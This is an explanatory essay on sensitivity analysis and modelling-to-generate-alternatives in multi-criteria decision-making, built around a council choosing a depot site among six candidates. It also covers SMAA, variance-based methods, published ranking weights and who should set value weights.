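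Many analysts test one weight at a time, which can mislead. Suppose the analyst splits saving into building costs and running costs, and quietness into day and night. Each site keeps its original points on both halves of each criterion, and all four weights are 0.25. The analyst then raises and lowers each weight by 20%, adjusting the other three in proportion. B wins all eight tests, because the total weight on saving stays between 0.467 and 0.533.

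But a councillor who cares more about noise than the analyst assumed would probably care more about it both by day and by night. If both noise weights rise by 20% and both saving weights fall by 20%, the total weight on saving is 0.4, and D wins 66 to 62. D ties when each of the four weights moves by just 0.028 in these directions. If the analyst changes only one weight at a time, that weight has to move by 0.083, three times as far.

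Varying everything at once takes more computation. According to *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*, the computational load of one well-known method may discourage its use in decision conferences, where people want results almost immediately. The paper examines reducing this load by solving fewer optimisation problems and by using distances between weights instead.

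### Counting how often each site wins

In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). They work out which preferences would make each option the best, rather than asking the decision makers for their preferences, as is usual.

In *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, Tervonen (2007) sets out the mathematics. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over the possible weights, with density $p(w)$. If the measurements are exact and $W_x$ is the set of weights at which option $x$ comes first, the acceptability index of $x$ is

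$$b_x = \int_{W_x} p(w)\, dw.$$

This is the share of the weights, under that distribution, at which $x$ wins. The average of those weights is the option's central weight vector,

$$w^c_x = \frac{1}{b_x} \int_{W_x} w\, p(w)\, dw,$$

which Tervonen interprets as the preferences of a typical supporter of $x$. With many criteria, the computer estimates both by drawing thousands of random weights and counting. For the depot, we can read them off the thresholds.

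The original method counts only first places, which can favour extreme options over good compromises. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) therefore extends it to every rank. The results below assume that every $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Site | First | First or second | Last | Central weight on saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.6% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 0.86 |
| B | 27.0% | 61.5% | 0% | 0.58 |
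| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| D | 19.4% | 52.9% | 0% | 0.35 |
| E | 25.0% | 38.5% | 50.0% | 0.13 |
| F | 0% | 7.1% | 0% | None |

A ranks first most often, but it ranks last at half of all weights. B ranks first slightly less often, but it is in the top two at more than 60% of weights and is never last.

C has an index of zero although it is on the frontier. Tervonen says a zero means only that an option never wins under the assumed kind of score. Varying the weights doesn't test the choice of formula. C does win at some weights under the largest-weighted-shortfall score, which would give it an index of about 14%.

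SMAA also produces a confidence factor, the probability that an option wins at its own central weights when the measurements are uncertain. Suppose D's true quietness is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100, and the analyst knows everything else exactly. At D's central weight, D beats E only if D's quietness is at least 84, so its confidence factor is 80%. If B's quietness is equally uncertain, from 40 to 60, B wins at its central weight across the whole range, so its confidence factor is 100%. When an attractive option has a low confidence factor, Tervonen advises collecting better data before choosing it.

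The method suits public decisions in which nobody will state a preference. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999) applied it to the Helsinki cargo harbour in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*. They could not use the decision makers' preferences, so they described the typical weights that led to each plan. Tervonen and his colleagues used SMAA to narrow ten groups of lifts for a tall building to four, one of which was clearly the best compromise. IMI PROTECT, a European research project on medicines, tried the method on three drugs. Its guide, *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, says the results are simple to interpret but producing them takes more mathematical and computing knowledge.

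### Who chooses the distribution?

The percentages depend on how the analyst spreads probability over the weights. Tervonen uses an even spread to represent a "total lack of preference information", but an analyst could also use other spreads to represent ignorance, and different spreads favour different sites.

| How the analyst spreads the weights | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with $w$ from 0 to 1 | 29% | 27% | 19% | 25% |
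| Evenly, with $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Evenly over three criteria, with quietness split into day and night | 8% | 23% | 25% | 44% |
| One third each at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Each of the four sites leads in one row. The second row suits an analyst who thinks any reasonable person gives the criteria roughly equal weight. In the third row, the analyst claims to know as little about the weights as in the first. But with three criteria, saving receives a third of the weight on average, so the quietest site leads.

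The last row uses the weights of the three councillors who disagreed. B ranks first under their average weight, yet it is none of the councillors' first choice. This row comes closest to counting votes, because each third of the weight represents a real person. In the other rows, a share of 27% doesn't mean that 27% of residents would choose B, or that B has a 27% chance of being right.

The share of weights at which an option wins also depends on the scale. If A withdraws and the original scales stay in place, B wins at 56% of weights. If the analyst rescales the remaining results to run from 0 to 100 again, B's share falls to 46%, because the same even spread of weights now covers different exchange rates.

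A spread of weights is easier to defend if it reflects the preferences people have stated. Corrente and colleagues apply SMAA only to value functions that fit the person's stated preferences, and count how often one option beats another across those functions. For the councillor who preferred D to B and B to E, D wins at every weight that fits her choices, so its index is 100% whatever spread the analyst uses over those weights.

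### Thirteen sites for a power plant

Butler, Jia and Dyer (1997), in *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models*, showed how much the choice of random weights can affect a practical problem. Hyde gives the data for the problem, which was to choose among 13 sites for a coal power plant on six criteria. The weights were 0.52 for cost, 0.19 for air quality, 0.17 for site biology, 0.07 for socio-economic effects, 0.03 for impact on fish and 0.02 for "line biology". With these weights, site 5 scored highest, at 0.92, ahead of site 4 at 0.89.

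Butler and colleagues then drew 5,000 completely random sets of weights. Site 6 came first in half of them, and site 5 had an average rank of only 7.22. Site 5 probably ranked low because it scored 0.14 out of 1 on line biology, though it was excellent on cost. The random weights averaged one sixth for each criterion, so line biology counted for about eight times as much as in the original analysis and cost for about a third as much.

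When Butler and colleagues drew random weights but kept the criteria in their original order of importance, site 5 returned to the top group with sites 4 and 6. Site 13, which had done well under completely random weights, dropped considerably. It scored only 0.47 on cost, which now always had the largest weight.

The second simulation is more useful to anyone who trusts the original order. The first includes many weights that the people involved would have rejected, such as those that put line biology above cost, so site 5's poor average there is little reason to abandon it. But the second simulation didn't clearly separate sites 4, 5 and 6, so the original winner was less secure than its score suggested.

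Hyde repeated the exercise with uncertain measurements as well as uncertain weights, and found that sites 4, 5, 6 and 8 were all serious contenders. The three inputs that most affected site 5's score were its measurements for cost and air quality and the weight on line biology. Butler and colleagues had given no error ranges, so Hyde assumed that most measurements could be wrong by 0.2 either way. Hyde also let the weight on line biology range from 0.01 to 0.12, up to six times its original value, which helps explain why that weight seemed so influential.

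### Should the council debate the weights or measure the noise again?

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a result between its causes. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ an uncertain input, the main effect of $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

To find the numerator, the analyst fixes $X_i$ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as $X_i$ changes. If the inputs are independent, the main effects add up to at most 1, and any shortfall comes from interactions between inputs.

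Suppose the council's weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and D's advantage over B in quietness anywhere from 20 to 60 points. The analyst can study the size of B's lead over D, or only which of the two is ahead.

| Source of variation | Size of B's lead | Which site is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 44% | 27% |
| Difference in quietness | 55% | 33% |
| The two together | 1% | 40% |

The lead is almost the sum of two separate effects, one from the weight on quietness and one from the noise gap. Which site is ahead depends far more on the combination of the two, because a higher weight on quietness may change the winner only if the noise gap is also large. An analyst who varied one input at a time, holding the other at its middle value, would miss those combinations.

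On either measure, settling the noise gap would remove slightly more of the variation than settling the weight, so the council might do better to pay for another noise survey before resuming the debate. As with SMAA, the percentages depend on the assumed ranges. Bregar and colleagues mention that Saltelli has used such methods to find which single input an analyst should fix to reduce the variance most, and how few inputs the analyst would have to fix to reduce it to a target.

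### Weight and influence in published rankings

Publishers of international indices and university league tables also combine criteria with weights. Readers usually take a weight of 20% to mean that the indicator accounts for a fifth of the result. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) tested whether this was true of six indices, including the Human Development Index and two popular university league tables. They used the main effect again, but measured variation between the countries or universities in each index. In many cases, an indicator's stated importance differed greatly from its main effect.

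One cause is that some indicators vary more than others. Suppose a league table gives teaching and research equal weights, but universities' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points for research and 5 for teaching. If the two scores are uncorrelated, research accounts for $400/(400+25)$, or 94%, of the variance in the total.

The other cause is correlation. Suppose three indicators have equal weights and equal spreads, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to either. If the relationships are linear, the first two each have a main effect of 75%, and the third has one of 21%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the effects of the first two overlap.

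Adjusting the weights doesn't always help. Suppose the publisher wants the first indicator to be twice as influential as the second. Even with no weight, the second still varies with the first, and its main effect is $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the first's, so no set of non-negative weights can achieve the 2:1 ratio. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations in real data often prevented developers from giving indicators the importance they had declared.

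Whether this mismatch is a fault depends on what the publisher means by a weight. If a weight is a rate of exchange, as in the depot example, an indicator on which everyone scores about the same should have little influence, like safety in the family's choice of car. The mismatch is a fault when the publisher presents the weights as shares of importance, which is how Paruolo and colleagues say people understand them.

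Correlation between indicators can also make a ranking look more secure than it is. If the publisher moved weight from the first indicator to the second, the order would hardly change, because the two contain nearly the same information. That stability wouldn't be evidence that either one measures a university's quality.

### A robust choice can still be wrong

Bregar and colleagues cite Hites and others, who call a conclusion robust if it is true for all or almost all plausible sets of inputs. By this standard, B is a robust choice for a council whose members all accept weights between 0.45 and 0.7. But the council decided which weights were plausible, and residents who would pay more for quiet may disagree with its range. If the range were 0.3 to 0.4, D would be just as robust.

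An option can have a steady score, which people sometimes take as a sign of robustness, without ever being the best. C has the steadiest score of the six sites, falling only from 60 to 50 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, but it never wins. B's score rises from 50 to 80 over the same range, ending 30 points above C's. Stewart, French and Rios (2013) make a related point about comparing strategies across possible futures in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*. They warn that treating robustness mechanically, as low variability, may not capture how well a strategy achieves its goals.

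The most robust result in the depot example is that B beats F. No sweep, smallest-change calculation or simulated set of weights could reverse it. But a resident who would miss the market square could accept all those calculations and still want the town to build at F.

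## What if something that matters was never made an objective?

B scores higher than F at every weight, but neither criterion covers the market square, which building at F would spare. At equal weights F is 7.5 points behind B, so if the square is worth more than that, F is the best of the six sites. F gives up 10 points of saving and 5 of quietness, so if a point of either is worth £10,000 a year, the square has to be worth at least £150,000 a year to justify choosing F.

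E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, raised this objection in 1979 in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. He argued that planning models often leave out important elements, so the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the dominated options. He was criticising multi-criteria models as well as least-cost ones. An analyst who computes the frontier discards F before the council has looked at it, and sweeping the weights cannot recover it.

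A missing fact can also count against the site that seemed best. Suppose the council learns that the ground at B floods and rules B out. Only B dominates F, so F then joins the frontier and has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is between 0.53 and 0.6. A council that received only the original frontier would not know that F was available.

The analyst could add the square as a third criterion. If F gets 100 points for sparing it and the other sites get 0, F joins the frontier. With saving and quietness still weighted equally, F wins once the square has more than 7% of the weight. But this only works if someone has thought of the square and is willing to score it. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins say that the issues missing from a model may be qualitative, unknown, or not revealed by the decision makers. In an earlier paper, *Methods for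 Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981), they assume that a model usually omits at least one objective.

Another paper called *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Willis and Petraglia, 1987) gives an example from nutrition. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. His answer was wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Two years later, an exact calculation replaced the milk with beef liver. Neither calculation considered taste or variety. Both matter even to a cook who cares only about nutrition, because people in schools and prisons throw away food they dislike and miss its nutrients.

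### Hop, Skip and Jump

Brill's remedy was to use the optimiser to generate plans for people to examine, instead of treating its output as the answer. This is called modelling to generate alternatives. It relies on the fact that many plans can score almost the same but differ drastically in what gets built. Some of them may be much better than others on matters that nobody modelled.

The original method is called Hop, Skip and Jump. For a problem in which lower cost is better, it works like this:

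1. The computer finds the cheapest plan, with cost $c^*$.
2. The analyst chooses an acceptable extra cost $a$, which is the slack, and sets a limit of $T = c^* + a$.
3. The computer lists everything the first plan uses, then looks for the plan within the limit that uses as little of it as possible.
4. It adds whatever the new plan uses to the list and searches again.
5. It stops when it finds nothing new or the analyst has enough plans.

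If $x_k$ is the amount of item $k$ in a plan and $K$ is the list of items used so far, each search after the first solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{k \in K} x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(x) \le T$$

and the problem's original constraints.

Suppose a town has to treat 10 units of wastewater and can divide them among four plants. Each plant can treat at most 6 units, and a unit costs £10, £11, £12 or £13 depending on the plant. The analyst allows a slack of £8.

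| Search | What the computer minimises | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | £104 |
| 2 | Use of plants 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | £112 |
| 3 | Use of plants 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | £112 |

After the third search, all four plants are on the list. Every plan uses 10 units of them in total, so the computer can't reduce that total and the search stops. For a cost increase of under 8%, the town has found two very different ways to treat its wastewater. One of them might avoid a plant that smells, even though the model doesn't include smell.

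Chang and colleagues tried the method on a larger wastewater problem, with treatment plants and the pipes that connect them. They obtained three alternatives with a slack of 10% and three with a slack of 5%. In the 1982 paper, the method was applied to a regional planning commission's model and produced drastically different land-use plans, all of which did well on the modelled objectives.

### Recovering site F

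The same steps work for the depot, with a score to maximise instead of a cost to minimise. At equal weights B wins with 65 points. A slack of 12% sets the limit at 57.2, and only B, D and F reach it. The first search returns B. In the second, D and F are equally unlike B, because a plan either uses a site or doesn't. The computer should choose D, which scores higher. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) extend their own search so that it doesn't return a plan when a cheaper one is just as different. The third search avoids both B and D, and returns F.

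The calculation doesn't include the square, so the method has only given the council a chance to notice it. If the analyst shows the councillors only a table of scores, F will look like a slightly worse version of B. They need a map or a visit to see why anyone would want F.

Once F is on the list, its supporters have to argue for it. Otherwise people could defend any poor site by claiming it had some benefit the model missed. The scores show how large that benefit would have to be. Compared with B, F would cost the town £100,000 a year in lost savings and leave the neighbourhood slightly noisier. The councillors can discuss whether the square is worth that without agreeing on its exact value.

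### How much slack?

F appears only if the slack is large enough. At equal weights, the council would see these sites:

| Slack | Sites shown |
|---|---|
| Less than 7.7% | B |
| 7.7% to 11.5% | B, D |
| 11.5% to 15.4% | B, D, F |
| 15.4% to 23.1% | B, C, D, F |
| 23.1% or more | All six |

An analyst who chose a slack of 10% would miss F. That is a common choice, and *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) uses it in a study of Portugal. The slack is a value judgement because it limits how much the town may give up for things nobody has measured, and the analyst has to set it without knowing what those things are.

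A percentage is also a poor way to express slack when the score has no natural zero. If A withdraws and the analyst rescales the criteria, adjusting the weights to keep the old exchange rate between saving and quietness, B scores 63.0 and F scores 51.9. Neither site has changed, but F is now nearly 18% behind, so a slack of 12% excludes it. Expressing the slack as a sum of money avoids this problem. If the council allows sites that are up to £160,000 a year worse than the best, it sees B, D and F whether or not A is in the table. Studies that minimise cost alone can safely use percentages, since a cost of zero always means the same thing.

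The council could also set a separate limit on each criterion, an option Chang and colleagues allow when a problem has several objectives. If it starts from B and lets saving and quietness each fall by up to 15 points, it gets B and F. It no longer gets D, which is quieter than B but saves 50 points less.

Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, looked for evidence of how much slack is realistic. She modelled the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014 using historical costs and demand, and compared the cheapest possible path with what happened. Over the whole period, the actual path cost 16% more at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. When she varied the costs, demand and technical assumptions in 500 runs at each rate, the excess ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one.

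Part of this excess came from objectives that the model left out. In the early 1990s Britain built many gas power stations, despite evidence that they could cost more than those they replaced, partly because the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the established generators. After 2005, climate policy led to more renewable power, which was too expensive to be favoured in the model. But the model also had perfect foresight. Its results took account of the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which real investors could not foresee. The figure of 9% to 23% therefore combines what people were willing to pay for other goals with the cost of not knowing the future, so a council can't use it to decide how much slack to allow.

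Trutnevyte's model shows how widely paths can differ when a modest extra cost is allowed. She generated 500 paths that cost up to 23% more than the cheapest. The capacity of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by between 10 and 40 gigawatts across these paths. Some included wind farms, but the cheapest path did not. Optimising for several criteria may still miss this variety. Trutnevyte cites a study by Hara of vehicle fleets, with cost and carbon emissions as the two criteria. Fleets that were up to 0.5% worse than the frontier on one criterion were more diverse than those on it.

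One could ask people how much extra they would pay. In Swiss interviews that Trutnevyte reports, various stakeholders said they would accept costs 30% higher if the energy system met other goals, such as environmental ones. She warned that what people say in interviews may not reflect the real world, but Bergup and colleagues cite her paper as showing that people generally accept up to 30%.

An experiment in the Arctic supports her caution. For *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025), Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues worked in Longyearbyen, a small town on Svalbard that has closed its coal power station and now relies on diesel. They computed 56,050 workable energy systems that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set the investment in wind, solar power, heat storage, hydrogen and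 imported green fuels. The program ruled out combinations that would not meet demand, and showed how each choice affected costs, prices, emissions, land use, the view and the town's vulnerability to disruption.

Half of the residents designed systems that cost at least 91% more than the cheapest one, though the median extra cost they said they would accept was 15%. Almost half had also said that electricity prices were a priority. If the analysts had set the slack at 15%, they would have excluded most of the systems that residents went on to design, but a slack of 91% would have included systems that many residents said they didn't want to pay for.

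Vågerö and colleagues suggest that residents may not have understood the total cost, or may have expected the Norwegian government, which already subsidises the town heavily, to pay. The experiment's design could also have affected the result. Everyone started from the same arbitrary system, which may have influenced their final choice, and most spent only 5 to 20 minutes on the task. The researchers had prepared an information sheet, but as far as they know nobody read it.

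A better approach is to try several slacks rather than commit to one in advance. Bergup and colleagues generated plans at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. An analyst can also publish the slack at which each plan first appears, as in the depot table. The council then judges whether a plan is worth its extra cost, which is easier than deciding how much it would pay for unspecified benefits. Someone still has to choose the highest slack to try, but a generous limit does little harm if people can see what each plan costs.

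### What counts as different?

Suppose the council has time to consider only two sites. If the analyst compares the sites by their scores, D is far from B, with 50 points less for saving and 40 more for quietness, while F is close to B on both. The analyst therefore shows B and D. But F might be across town from B, and D just down the road from B. An analyst who compared the sites by physical distance would then show B and F.

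Chang and colleagues prefer to measure what a plan would have people do as well as its results. They criticise an earlier method that compared only results when picking dissimilar plans from the frontier. If two plans have similar results but put the buildings in different places, they are especially likely to differ on something nobody measured.

There are many ways to compare the plans themselves. In the wastewater problem, Chang and colleagues could count how many plants and pipes changed location, or add up how much their capacities changed. To combine the two, they would have needed to decide how much a change of location counts relative to a change of capacity. They thought this would be hard to settle before seeing the alternatives, so they suggested using one measure at a time. They also pointed out that plans can all differ from the cheapest one and still resemble each other. Hop,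 Skip and Jump reduces this risk by comparing each new plan with all the previous ones.

Lombardi and Pfenninger's reply is to let people's choices show which differences matter. People look through a first set of plans and pick their favourites, without having to give reasons. The computer then works out what is unusual about each favourite and searches for more plans like it. Lombardi and Pfenninger tested this on a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal, in these steps:

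1. They generated 260 energy systems, each costing at most 10% more than the cheapest.
2. They made up five preferences: few energy imports, no region with too many wind farms, little new infrastructure, little reliance on large centrally planned projects, and little hydrogen.
3. For each preference, they took the best 10% of the systems and picked one at random to stand for people's favourite.
4. The computer flagged any technology whose capacity in that favourite was more than 15% above or below the average.
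5. It then generated 270 new systems with more or less of the flagged technologies.

Lombardi and Pfenninger scored all the systems on the five preferences with equal weights. They counted a system as close to consensus if its score was within 25% of the best. About 1% of the original systems met this standard, compared with 18% of the new ones. The new set had more systems that satisfied four of the five preferences, but fewer with little new infrastructure. The drop was a side effect of the method, since asking for more of a technology usually means building more of it.

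The test shows that the search can follow preferences nobody has put into words. It doesn't show that real people would agree more often, because the researchers invented the preferences and judged the results by them. The search may also misinterpret a choice. The favourite that stood for "little hydrogen" happened to have many solar farms and a larger electricity grid, so the search looked for more of those too. Lombardi and Pfenninger see this as useful detail, but with only one randomly chosen favourite per preference, some of these features could be accidental. The 15% threshold is also arbitrary. Lowering it to 10% improved the results for new infrastructure but worsened them for central planning.

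In the depot example, if a councillor picked F, the computer would look for sites with similar features, whether or not she mentioned the square. But she could pick F only if it was in the first set.

A measure of difference can only help with options that the model includes. Some residents of Longyearbyen wanted coal, nuclear or geothermal power, or wanted the town to use less energy, but none of the 56,050 systems included these options. The researchers had excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because a reactor would be too large for the town.

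### Too many alternatives

People can't examine hundreds of plans, whether they come from a frontier or from a search like this. Willis and Petraglia cite the psychologist George Miller's observation that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. They accept that an analyst has to choose a few plans to present, but warn that analysts who choose by judgement may favour the plans they like.

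Bergup and colleagues dealt with this problem by ranking the plans. They studied how Ruhr University Bochum, a large German university, could supply its campus with carbon-free energy by 2045. They asked 16 people, including managers, students, staff and members of a climate group, what mattered to them, and turned the answers into eleven measures, including running costs, staffing, land use and the number of lorries on campus. They then grouped technologies by their effect on each measure and searched for plans that used as much or as little of each group as possible. This produced 691 alternatives, including the cheapest. They covered a significantly wider range of investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and space on campus than the plans found by a standard search that varied one technology at a time.

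In a second round of interviews, eleven stakeholders gave weights for the measures and said how far a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another. Most rejected the simple weighted sum. Bergup and colleagues used these answers to rank all 691 plans for each stakeholder. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th. It was in the top 10% for only three of the eleven stakeholders, and no plan was in the top 10% for all of them.

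But the stakeholders agreed on parts of the plan. Every plan in any stakeholder's top 10% made full use of deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the university's data centre, although neither was essential across the 691 plans as a whole. The stakeholders disagreed mainly about heat pumps and about boilers that burn biomethane or wood pellets. The university could therefore commit to the geothermal plant and focus its discussion on the rest.

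This is a good way to make a long list manageable, but it partly defeats the purpose of generating alternatives. A plan whose main advantage is not among the eleven measures gets no credit for it in the ranking, and may fall outside everyone's top 10%. The interviews, held before the search began, made this less likely because people could say what mattered to them. But several stakeholders said that a reliable supply was important, and Bergup and colleagues could not include it because their model didn't represent it.

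An analyst can instead shorten the list without ranking it. Willis and Petraglia describe cluster analysis, in which the computer groups similar plans and the analyst presents one from each group. A plan with a hidden advantage is then more likely to stay on the list, because it only has to be unusual. The analyst still has to choose how to measure difference, and the plan presented from a group may lack the feature that would have made another plan in that group attractive.

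Hop, Skip and Jump avoids much of this work by producing only a few plans. For the depot it produces three, which any council could discuss in an evening. But an analyst who kept only the two with the highest scores would remove F again.

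## Should value weights be exposed or built into the score?

An analyst who shows the council only the two highest-scoring sites keeps F out of the debate. If the analyst reports only the winner, "build at B", the council also can't tell that the calculation used equal weights, or that a slightly lower weight on saving would have made D the winner. We can distinguish four ways of treating a weight before asking whether the analyst should say more.

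| Treatment of the weight | What the council receives |
|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | Build at B. |
| Fixed and published | Build at B, counting a point of quietness as £10,000 a year. |
| Published with a sweep | The same, plus a note that D wins if a point of quietness is worth more than £12,500, and A wins if it is worth less than £4,000. |
| Left open | The points for every site, and a slider for the weight. |

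A weight is built into the score if it is fixed and hidden. A weight is exposed only if the analyst presents it as a value judgement and shows what changing it would do, so a "0.5" listed without explanation in a technical annex is public but not exposed.

Leaving the weight open works well for decisions that people make for themselves. A student can set her own weights in a university league table and apply to whichever university comes top. But the depot is a shared decision. Three councillors who set the slider to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 get D, D and A, and they still have to agree on one site. A resident who accepts no rate of exchange between money and quiet has no setting to choose.

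Some decisions combine both approaches. Drawing on their experience of advising decision makers, Purshouse and McAlister (2013) find in *Multi-objective Optimisation for Social Cost Benefit Analysis* that senior officials may let experts set the weights among a project's benefits. The experts reduce the benefits to one score, which the officials weigh against the cost. The officials can ask to see the separate benefits. If nobody asks, the weights stay built into the score, although everyone can see the trade-off between benefit and cost.

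### Who has the authority to set a weight?

An acoustic engineer can measure how much lorry noise reaches a bedroom, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how much the town should spend to reduce it. If she fixes the weight $w$ herself, she makes a choice that belongs to someone else.

In *Evaluation of Decision Models for Environmental Management*, a report for the United States Environmental Protection Agency, Sorrentino (1985) similarly distinguishes the analyst who builds a model from the person who decides. He warns that analysts may mould a problem to fit the techniques they know, and may assume away an essential part of it without noticing. He also observes that most social scientists have given up the idea that society has a single value function for its decisions to maximise. Without such a function, there is no correct weight for an analyst to discover, so somebody has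 to choose one.

The people with the authority to choose the weights often don't choose them. Sorrentino notes that the agency's aim of protecting the public interest gives no precise guidance for its negotiations with U.S. Steel over the company's discharges, so the officials negotiating have to settle the trade-off themselves. British guidance cited by Purshouse and McAlister is a little more specific, calling for the informed preferences of people as a whole, as far as these can be measured and averaged. But officials may consult experts instead of the public, and the earlier example of the three councillors shows that averaging preferences can lead to a site that none of them wants.

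The argument so far concerns who should set the weight, not whether it should be published. The council could vote for $w = 0.5$ in a closed meeting and pass the number to the analyst, who would then not be usurping anyone's authority. The case for publication also requires the premise that residents are entitled to judge how the council used its authority.

### Value judgements inside the measurements

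Even an analyst who leaves $w$ to the council may make value judgements while establishing the facts. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known argument for this. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.

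For example, suppose the ground at B has a 25% chance of flooding. Flooding would cost £500,000 a year, which would cut B's saving from 80 points to 30. B would then save 67.5 points on average. The council could compare the sites on their average scores.

| Weight on saving | B's average score | Best other site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.75 | D, with 60 |
| 0.6 | 60.5 | A and F, with 60 each |

A councillor with a weight of 0.5 should now build at D, and one with a weight of 0.6 should still build at B. If a surveyor reports only that the ground at B is suitable, the first councillor gets the wrong site by her own standards, and if he reports that it is unsuitable, the second one does. Either report implies a judgement about money and noise, though the surveyor may never have thought about noise.

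Rudner's critics replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. The surveyor can report the 25% and let each councillor combine it with her own weight. That works in this example, and it is a good reason to publish probabilities along with weights. But the 25% is an estimate, and the surveyor had to decide how many holes to drill and when the results were good enough to report. A more cautious surveyor might have kept drilling. The surveyor could publish the uncertainty in his estimate too, but he would still have to decide when to stop and write the report.

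Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had flaws but defends his conclusion that value judgements are unavoidable, at least for people who advise governments, for deep-seated practical reasons. If she is right, the surveyor will still make some of the town's value judgements even when the weight is exposed. The council can at least ask him to report a number where, by using a word like "suitable", he would be making the decision for it.

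### Mapping the alternatives

Besides varying one weight, an analyst can work out what the town would build under several different views of what matters, including some that can't be expressed as a value of $w$.

| View | Site |
|---|---|
| A point of quietness is worth £10,000 a year | B |
| A point of quietness is worth £20,000 a year | D |
| No neighbourhood should have a quietness below 60, and after that the town should save as much as it can | C |
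| A point of quietness is worth £10,000 a year, and sparing the market square is worth £200,000 | F |

C and F appear here although neither wins at any weight in the sweep. The map can also show whether people disagree about values or about facts. Suppose two residents both value a point of quietness at £11,000. On the published figures, D's 40 extra points are worth £440,000, which is less than the £500,000 that B saves, so both should support B. If one of them supports D because he thinks the noise survey understated its advantage by 10 points, arguing about values won't help, and the town should measure the noise again.

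Someone still has to choose the table's rows. Readers may take four rows to be the only four reasonable views, and a resident whose view is missing may find it harder to be heard than if the analyst had published no table. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking residents for their views before drawing up the table, but can't include every view, because a table with 50 rows would be as hard to use as a frontier with 50 sites.

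### What objectors can do with a visible weight

If the council builds at B and keeps its weight secret, residents can still infer that it values a point of quietness at between £4,000 and £12,500, because B is the best site only within that range. If the council refuses a year later to pay £8,000 a point for a quieter road surface, the range narrows to between £4,000 and £8,000. Outsiders can work out a hidden weight from enough decisions, provided that the council applies it consistently, but only after the depot has been built.

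If residents know the weight before the council decides, they can challenge it. Someone might point out that the council valued quiet at £15,000 a point in its last planning inquiry, and ask why the figure is now £10,000. Nobody could notice this mismatch if the weight were hidden.

A sweep shows which of these challenges could change the choice. A figure of £11,000 would not, but one of £13,000 would. If the council publishes only its own figure, it may spend an evening on a disagreement that could not change the choice.

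Publishing the weights also has drawbacks. A councillor who is reluctant to say how much other people's sleep should count might declare the weight that is easiest to defend instead of the one she believes in. Equal weights are tempting for this reason, because they sound fair to anyone who doesn't ask how each objective is scaled. Publishing a weight also doesn't correct anything by itself. If the council publishes it on the day the builders arrive, or never has to answer objections, residents only learn exactly what they lost.

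### Does a decision need one answer?

Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, argues against Pareto methods because a frontier is a set of designs, and a town can build only one. In his view, dominance filters the options but doesn't identify which to choose, and groups that design something together need a single best-fitting solution. He would build people's preferences into the optimisation from the start so that it returns one design.

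He thinks that only people can set objectives, and one of his conditions for a good method is that everyone involved can freely specify their own preferences and weights. So his weights are open at the beginning and fixed during the calculation. His objection applies to an analyst who computes the frontier and stops there, but not to one who recommends B and publishes the sweep, because that analyst has given one answer.

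Wolfert also objects that dominance assumes everyone wants more of each criterion, when some people may want less. A shopkeeper near the depot might welcome the lorry drivers as customers and want a busier street, so B's extra quietness would count against it. The analyst's claim that nobody could prefer F on these two criteria would then be false. This is a fair criticism of the frontier, but a single score would also have to account for such disagreements.

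The council does need one site, but it can choose it by calculation or by vote. Averaging the three councillors' weights selects B, and a vote selects D. Both procedures produce a single site, so the need for one isn't a reason to prefer either.

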